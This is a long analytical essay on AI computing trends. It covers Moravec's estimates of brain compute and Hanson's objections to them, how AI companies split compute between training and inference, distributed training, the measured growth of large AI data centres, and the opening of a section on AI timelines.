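Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

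The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. He checked this against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of this power when it beat Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for the game. This check is weak because he had no independent estimate of Kasparov's efficiency.

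Moravec assumed that such a machine would make economic sense only if it cost less than a person, say about $1,000, and predicted that they would arrive in the 2020s. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. If capacity doubled every year, as he thought it was doing at the time, that would take until about 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and doubling every two years gives 2033. His prediction therefore allowed for somewhat slower growth than he was seeing.

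The journal published readers' objections and Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which implies only 1 to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure was therefore too small, but this estimate makes it too large.) He also estimated 10 billion MIPS from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than number, since one large neuron could evolve as easily as two small ones. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is 20 years of progress if capacity doubles every 18 months.

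If we accept Moravec's own figure, his 1998 forecast was about right on the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, can in theory do about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is inexact, because an operation is not quite an instruction and a card is not a complete computer.

His earlier forecast was badly wrong. In the 1978 essay he estimated that the brain had a million times the computing power of a PDP-10, and he expected that much power to be available for a million dollars within ten years. This required the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in a decade, but it falls only about a hundredfold if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. His estimate of what the brain needs also rose about a hundredfold between the two articles.

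AI companies did not wait for cheap machines, although Moravec predicted in 1998 that AI would have to. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person. A machine with his 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 160,000 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4. But he had also described how such spending could pay off. A robot's software, he wrote, could learn once on a factory's large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, and the factory could then copy the result into any number of robots. If millions of people use the copies, a very expensive training run costs little per person.

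### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to have determined how fast AI advanced. If it was the median researcher's, funders could have sped up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the most powerful computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how powerful that was, and he had given figures only for typical machines. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

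Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer, and that John McCarthy and others had taught their students that they didn't need one. Most of the few supercomputers that existed went to nuclear weapons laboratories and to the National Security Agency for codebreaking. Some AI groups got Connection Machines but hardly used them. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep realigning two grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing messages that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the 20 MIPS of the workstation on his desk.

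Moravec answered the question about the largest machine well, because a computer's nominal power is a poor guide to what a program can get from it, and he had measured the difference. He had more difficulty with the suggestion about dismissing researchers. He agreed that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would have increased their power a hundredfold, worth about seven years of progress, but thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that spending the remaining 10 percent of the money on 1 percent of the researchers would still have given each of them ten times as much.

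Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected these fields to need a lot of computing. They had chosen fields that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and explained slow progress there by the huge amount of knowledge that someone had to enter. Faster machines would not obviously help with entering it. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had set targets for logical inferences per second and achieved little.

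Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that gathering this knowledge might not keep up with improvements in hardware. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power. He still thought that computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

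Later language models partly settle the disagreement between Moravec and Hanson. Moravec was right that faster machines would help with knowledge. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by processing text, and how much they can process depends on compute, so the shortage of knowledge was largely a shortage of computing power. But Hanson was right that something else was missing too, because the text also had to exist in machine-readable form, and in 1990 most of it did not.

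### Fewer researchers with larger computers

Moravec then built a small model to test Hanson's suggestion. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a basic computer with support. In year 1 that computer runs at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million. The cost of computing halves every year, so the basic computer reaches the threshold after about 20 years. A program with *k* times as much computing reaches it earlier by

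log₂(*k*) years

With 1,000 researchers, the field spends $200 million a year. Moravec considered dismissing some of them and giving the others larger computers. His figures leave much of the money unspent because he reassigned the dismissed researchers' computers but mostly forgot their salaries. With *N* researchers and the full $200 million, each could have the power of 2,000/*N* − 1 basic computers. The table compares the two calculations.

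| Researchers | Computing each (Moravec) | Yearly cost | Threshold reached | Computing each if they spend all $200 million | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $200 million | year 20 | 1 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | $150 million | year 19 | 3 | year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | $112.5 million | year 17 | 15 | year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | $101 million | year 13.4 | 199 | year 12.4 |

Moravec gave year 14 for the last case, presumably rounding up. In each of his scenarios, spending the rest of the money would less than double the computing, so it would bring the date forward by at most a year. His mistake therefore hardly affects the argument, even though it involves a large amount of money.

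He did not recommend dismissing anyone. He thought ten researchers could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many contributions depend on luck and a field needs "enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would produce with given machines. He added that if adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and then hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

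A crude version of what Hanson wanted treats discoveries and computing as two prerequisites, with the date set by whichever comes later. Suppose the discoveries take 5,000 researcher-years, however large the computers are. A thousand researchers would finish them in year 5 and then wait until year 20 for the hardware. Ten researchers would have the hardware in year 12 but need 500 years for the discoveries. The best number is about 290 researchers, who would have both in a little over 17 years. If the discoveries take 10,000 researcher-years, the best number is about 540, which saves less than a year and a half compared with a thousand. Concentrating the computers helps, but usually by much less than log₂(*k*) suggests.

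The advantage of concentration also depends on how quickly hardware gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every *d* years, *k* times as much computing is worth *d* × log₂(*k*) years of waiting. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by only about 1.3 times a year, doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a hundredfold concentration is worth about 17 years, compared with less than seven in Moravec's model. Moravec preferred to "hack patiently" because the wait was short. The wait is now much longer, which may help explain why companies spend so much to avoid it.

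### How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies now have far more compute than any laboratory Moravec knew, but they divide it among many uses. A company may be training its next large model while its researchers run hundreds of smaller experiments and it runs its released models for customers (inference).

Training the final version of a released model takes a small share of an AI company's spending on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models it never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final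 training runs made up 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of most runs from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 25 percent and a price of $2 per chip-hour give about 11 million chip-hours and $22 million. The estimates used ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the price, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. This makes final runs' estimated shares of spending uncertain too. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably take a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

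The evidence is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. They might, because they can copy what worked for the leaders and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model. Without that estimate, its share would fall to about 12 percent.

A growing share of computing spending has gone to serving customers. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, well under half of its R&D figure. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split between R&D and inference at roughly even. Anthropic's 2025 figures, which Epoch AI also took from press reports, imply $4.1 billion for R&D and about $2.7 billion for inference.

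If R&D gets half of a company's compute and final runs get a tenth of that, final runs use about 5 percent of the year's total. A single run can still occupy a much larger share of the company's chips while it lasts. For example, a run that took 20 percent of the chips for three months would use 5 percent of the year's compute.

A company's total compute can therefore grow quickly while its largest training run grows slowly, as happened on a smaller scale in Moravec's freeze. OpenAI's earlier models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres in the meantime, so they had more compute relative to the size of a run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest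 training runs needed.

This reserve would let a company suddenly increase the size of its largest run. Raising the share of its compute used for final runs from 5 to 50 percent would make them ten times as large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, growth alone would take about 20 months to produce the same increase. But a company making this shift would have to give up most of its experiments, most of its customers, or a good part of both. Customers are hard to give up because they pay for the compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. A tenfold shift therefore seems unlikely in normal times, though a twofold or threefold one would be much easier.

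The companies also share computing with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that these suppliers are also competitors and could put their own needs first. It has spent years building software that assigns its work to four kinds of chip in several clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. It has also begun leasing data centres that partners will run for it, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years.

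Renting computing on this scale can involve commitments made years ahead, unlike renting a thousand chips for an afternoon. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending, some of it under contracts that do not begin until 2028 or later. Forecasters can use such contracts to estimate roughly how much computing a company expects to have several years ahead, but not how the company will divide it.

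Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. A developer's computing power can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for some years if the developer takes a larger share, but not indefinitely.

### Companies and universities

Universities and governments once had the largest machines for AI. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40 to about 80 percent. The performance of the best private systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio of private to public performance doubled about every two years.

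These figures probably overstate the public sector's share, because the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of all capacity and governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The public figure also combines universities with government laboratories, whose machines are often reserved for other work. The largest public system, El Capitan, belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, as did many of the laboratories that had supercomputers in Moravec's day. El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of the largest company system.

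At $2 an hour and 25 percent utilisation, a university group with a $100,000 grant could rent about 4 × 10²² FLOP of cloud computing, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would take more than 30 years for the same grant to buy as much compute as that training run used.

That comparison overstates the disadvantage for most research. Once a company has trained a model, academics can pay to use it, or download it if the company has released it, without repeating the training. They can also study methods on small models. The experiments they can't run are mainly those that must be done at full size, so they are unlikely to be the first to find out what a much larger training run can do.

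### Training across separate sites

A developer who cannot get enough chips or electricity in one place can try to spread a training run across several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups must combine their changes to the model, and none can continue until all have finished. Moravec met the same difficulty on the Connection Machine, over much shorter distances.

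For a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers stored in two bytes each, a group has to send at least 20 gigabytes. Suppose one group would need 1,000 seconds to do all the work in a step, and 100 groups divide it evenly, so each needs ten seconds. The table shows how the connection affects the result.

| Connection | Sending time per step | Total time per step | Speed-up from 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
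| 400 gigabits per second, within a data centre | 0.4 seconds | 10.4 seconds | 96 times |
| 1 gigabit per second, over the internet | 160 seconds | 170 seconds | 6 times |
| The same, but exchanging only every 500 steps | 0.3 seconds on average | 10.3 seconds | 97 times |

The last row describes DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests on small models, eight groups did about as well as if they had exchanged results at every step, with 500 times less communication. The speed-up in the table is too high, though, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each step tends to improve the model less when there are many groups.

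In November 2024, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion numbers trained in this way on about a trillion fragments of text, using chips on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per number per fragment, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's run, completed the next year, used about 8,000 times as much. INTELLECT-1 showed that ordinary internet connections were fast enough to train a model of its size, but a larger run would have needed many more chips.

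Volunteers' home computers are also limited by memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, while an RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes, so a single copy would fill more than 80 such cards. Cards in different homes would have to exchange data many times within each training step, and DiLoCo does not reduce that traffic. The world's idle graphics cards have a great deal of computing power in total, but a forecaster should count very little of it towards the largest training runs.

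A company's own data centres are different because each can hold enough chips for a whole copy of the model, and the company can join them with fast optical fibre. At ten terabits per second, sending two terabytes takes less than two seconds. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to do this as single sites run short of electricity. So the power available at the largest site is a poor upper limit on the largest training run, at least for a company that owns several sites and the connections between them.

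## The growth of AI data centres

Outsiders can measure data centres better than most other parts of AI development, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than the details of a training run. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, which counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than ten kilometres apart.

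### Power, compute, cost and chips sold

IT power is the electrical power available to a data centre's computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so a site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of IT power needs a supply of 1,200 to 1,500 MW. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because chips are sometimes idle and equipment needs maintenance.

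Computing capacity is the combined peak speed of a site's AI chips. Epoch AI expresses it in H100 equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip:

H100 equivalents = peak FLOP per second / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The peak is for 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits. Epoch AI explains that Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

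The cost estimates are much cruder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres assumes $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. It uses the same figure for every site, so a site's estimated cost is proportional to its IT power and can't show whether data centres are getting cheaper.

Data on chip sales cover the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales calculates the number sold by dividing chipmakers' revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia, for example, earned $111 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025. At an average price of $30,000, that would be 3.7 million chips. If the true average were 20 percent higher, the count would be about 3.1 million.

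### Estimating a site from above

On a satellite photograph, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful clue. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more equipment than it can cool. Epoch AI's researchers count the units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products, and calculate

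IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The researchers used these figures to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions and within 1% of the estimate.

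When a company has disclosed its chips, the researchers can estimate a site's power more reliably by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. More often they have to estimate the number of chips from the power, and guess the type of chip from what the owner has recently bought. If a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip uses 1,000 watts, or 1,740 watts with its share of the servers and network, the site holds about 57,000 chips. If the owner had instead installed chips that do twice as much computation per watt, the estimate of computing capacity would be half the true figure, even though the power was right.

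The researchers check their power estimates against permits and company statements. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147. They believe that about 80 percent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some early estimates were much worse. In one, they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

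On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Thirteen months earlier it had covered about 15 percent, from 13 sites. The total for all listed sites has therefore risen partly because the researchers found more of them, which makes it a poor measure of how fast companies are building. The size of the largest listed site is a better measure, because the researchers look for the biggest sites first, though they may have missed one outside the United States.

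### The largest sites in December 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates of operating capacity, with computing capacity per megawatt calculated from them.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
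| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The current order is recent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. But Colossus 2 already had the most computing capacity, because the Amazon chips at New Carlisle do only about two-thirds as much computing per watt.

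New Carlisle led by about 10 percent in November, and Colossus 2 now leads by about 20 percent. Both leads are smaller than the usual error in these estimates, so the ranking by power is uncertain. The estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more accurate than most, because its owner has disclosed the types and numbers of chips.

The 99 sites in the database have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Most are in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

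### Growth rates and why they differ

The main measures have all grown quickly, but at different rates.

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 23 months |
| IT power of the largest site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months | 33 months |
| Compute of chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 30 months |
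| Performance of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 30 months |
| Power of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0 times | 12 months | 40 months |
| Hardware cost of leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months | 43 months |

The last column is calculated from the doubling time. A tenfold increase takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings, so with a doubling time of 7 months it takes about 23 months.

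Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. The gap between the two rates implies a yearly gain in compute per watt of

2^(12/7 − 12/10) ≈ 1.43

or about 43 percent. This is valid only if both rates cover the same period and much the same sites. These two nearly do, although the site with the most power is not always the one with the most compute. Dividing the recent growth in compute, 3.3 times a year, by the growth in power from 2019 to 2025, 2.0 times a year, would give a gain of 65 percent, which isn't the rate for any period.

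The record for the largest site can rise faster than sales for a while if companies put a growing share of new chips in their biggest data centres. In March 2026 New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100 equivalents, or 3.4 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimated chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. At the rates in the table, the largest site's share would double about every two and a half years, so it could keep rising for some time.

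Growth estimates also depend on the period they cover. Epoch AI's estimate from January 2026, which measured total capacity from 2022 onwards, was 3.3 times a year because it included the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

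Some of the difference may be noise. The seven-month figure rests on ten observations, each an estimate. When Epoch AI varied them at random in 1,000 simulations, the middle 90 percent of the growth rates ran from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At those rates, doubling could take about 5 to 10 months and a tenfold increase 17 to 33 months.

Pilz and colleagues give a more precise estimate from a longer record. Across 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened, performance grew between 2.4-fold and 2.7-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year. The largest number of chips in a leading system rose from 27,648 in 2019, in Summit at a government laboratory, to 200,000 in 2025, in xAI's first Colossus, while industry's share of total performance doubled. Pilz and colleagues also measured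 performance per watt directly and found that it rose 34 percent a year, somewhat less than the 43 percent that the recent records imply.

### Capacity to run AI agents

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast it can run a trained model. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. The chip may therefore spend much of its time waiting for data, in which case faster memory would help more than faster arithmetic.

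The difference is greatest for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools and checking the results. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Forecasters should still use the growth in peak speed to predict the size of the next training run, but it would badly mislead them about how many agents companies could run.

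*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculated that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. But demand seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). That gives companies a strong reason to use new sites to serve customers rather than to train models.

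### From a site to a training run

The largest run that a site could carry out is

compute of the run = peak FLOP per second × share of the site × utilisation × length in seconds

Colossus 2 has a peak of 1.475 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.9 × 10²¹, FLOP per second. The table compares three training runs it could do with Grok 4's, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Share of site | Length | Utilisation | Compute of the run | Multiple of Grok 4 |
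|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 days | 20% | 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 |
| 100% | 90 days | 30% | 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 14 |
| 100% | 180 days | 40% | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 36 |

The largest of these runs uses 24 times as much compute as the smallest. If record sites double in size every seven months, they take 32 months to grow that much. Someone who knew the exact size of Colossus 2 could therefore still be wrong about the compute of its largest run by more than two years' worth of growth. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but runs at half the speed, would halve the compute of all three runs.

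Developers seldom use a whole site for one training run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. The largest runs listed on *Power & grid demand*, a page of data about American data centres, are those for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all from 2025. Developers may since have done larger ones without disclosing enough for an estimate. A developer could also exceed the limit by joining several sites.

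Training for longer is not always worthwhile either. Suppose a run must finish by a certain date and can use only the capacity available when it starts, and that capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year. Starting later gives the run more capacity but less time. The best length is 1/ln(*g*) years, which is about ten months for *g* = 3.3. If training methods are also improving, the best length is shorter. Most of the future growth in training runs therefore has to come from more or faster chips.

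### Announced plans and operating capacity

Companies often announce a site's final size years before it opens, so earlier projections are worth checking against what happened. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave dates by which five sites would probably pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling. The last column shows the latest IT power figures multiplied by Epoch AI's usual allowance for overheads, which is 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for others.

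| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Estimated total power, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.7 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.2 GW |

Three of the five data centres had passed the mark by December. Colossus 2 was late, since in April it had only about half the computing capacity it would have in early November. Some of the apparent delays may be corrections to the estimates. Still, where the predicted dates were wrong, they were mostly too early.

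The projections for computing capacity were more accurate. According to the same announcement, Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents during 2026, and it has 1.475 million. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data up to May 2026, gives about 1.48 million for early December. Such close agreement is partly luck, because any single estimate could easily be 30 percent too high or too low.

The largest sites planned for 2028 are below the trend. The largest by power in the November ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is planned to reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would be about 4,000 MW by then. Computing capacity is closer to its trend. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, compared with about 5.3 million on the trend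 line, a difference Epoch AI considers within the normal range. Either growth in the power of single sites is about to slow, or companies will expand their plans.

On 6 December 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that Elon Musk had said Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2.5 GW, more than any site in the November ranking was expected to reach. A month earlier, Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach only 1,531 MW, in 2027. A forecaster should treat Musk's figure as a plan until satellite photographs show enough cooling equipment to support it, which is unusually easy to check.

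### What could slow the growth

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main obstacle. Extending their trends to June 2030 gave a leading supercomputer with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware, needing 9 GW of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Extending the faster trend since mid-2024 from Colossus 2's present size gives an even less plausible figure of about 23 GW by the same date, compared with New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW. A single site is very unlikely to need that much, if only because companies can spread their chips over several sites.

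Companies have also found ways around the wait for a grid connection. The first Colossus opened in 2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW and about a dozen gas turbines to supply the rest, according to Latitude Media. Others have copied the idea on a large scale. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. That is almost nine times the power capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, so developers will probably never build much of it. But the plans suggest that a slow grid connection is more of an added expense than an absolute limit.

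Local opposition could be harder to overcome with money. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. So far the opposition seems to have had little effect, since the map shows only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 operating or under construction.

Data centres take time to build, however much money a company has. Among the sites tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which took longer than projected. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible, and assumes that a building needs about 150 days after its roof is finished before it can operate, because workers still have to install and connect the racks. A forecaster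 can therefore already know about most of the very large sites of 2027. An unexpected site could open within two years, but is very unlikely to open within six months.

AI chip production depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Li and Bye treat its supply as the bottleneck and use projected shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make. The total computing capacity of those chips can still rise quickly when a new design arrives. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing capacity it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, while shipping only 65 percent more chips. One quarter of rapid growth doesn't establish a new trend, especially when it includes a switch to a more powerful chip.

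Money may be the firmest limit on growth over several years. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If the total compute of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as it did for leading supercomputers, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5/1.3, or about 1.9, each year. After two years, it would be around $3.7 trillion a year.

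There are signs that this growth is becoming harder to finance. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American GDP. But a case study of Anthropic, whose spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It could still become one later, because investors may be willing to pay for another doubling or two but unable to pay for a fourth.

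These limits affect one another. A shortage of memory or buildings leaves floor space or chips unused, so whichever resource is scarcest at the time will attract most of the money and engineers. Memory and construction seem the most likely constraints for the next year or two. Later in the decade, growth will probably slow because of its cost, unless AI earns enough to pay for it.

### Is any single data centre decisive?

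If Colossus 2 had never opened, Abilene would hold the record for computing capacity, with 1.019 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 is 1.45 times as large, a difference that growth with a seven-month doubling time would close in less than four months. This calculation overstates the effect of Colossus 2, because SpaceXAI or another buyer would presumably have put the chips in another building.

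The record for the largest AI data centre has also changed hands often, passing between sites belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta from August 2024 to May 2026. The biggest increase came in February 2025, when xAI doubled the record by enlarging the first Colossus. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, that would take a site about 150,000 times as large as the previous record holder, and no data centre will come close to that.

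A site can still matter a great deal to its owner, who may get to try a larger training run a few months before anyone else. That might make it decisive in a race between companies, but not for when the capability first exists. Things that every site needs are better candidates for a decisive step. If nobody had developed high-bandwidth memory, for example, all five of the largest data centres would have had to use much slower chips, and building a sixth would not have helped.

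## What computing trends and missing steps imply for AI timelines

The usual argument from computing trends to a date for advanced AI has four premises:

1. AI becomes more capable as developers use more compute and better methods.
2. Compute will keep growing and methods will keep improving.
3. Forecasters can estimate how much compute the target capability needs.
4. No missing step will hold AI back once developers have that much compute.

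If all four are true, the capability arrives when the available compute reaches the required amount. Forecasters usually count better methods as extra compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and adopts methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

### Evidence for the first two premises

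Researchers have tested the first premise by training language models of many sizes and measuring how badly each one predicts the next token. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The avoidable part falls smoothly as compute grows:

avoidable error ∝ compute^(−α)

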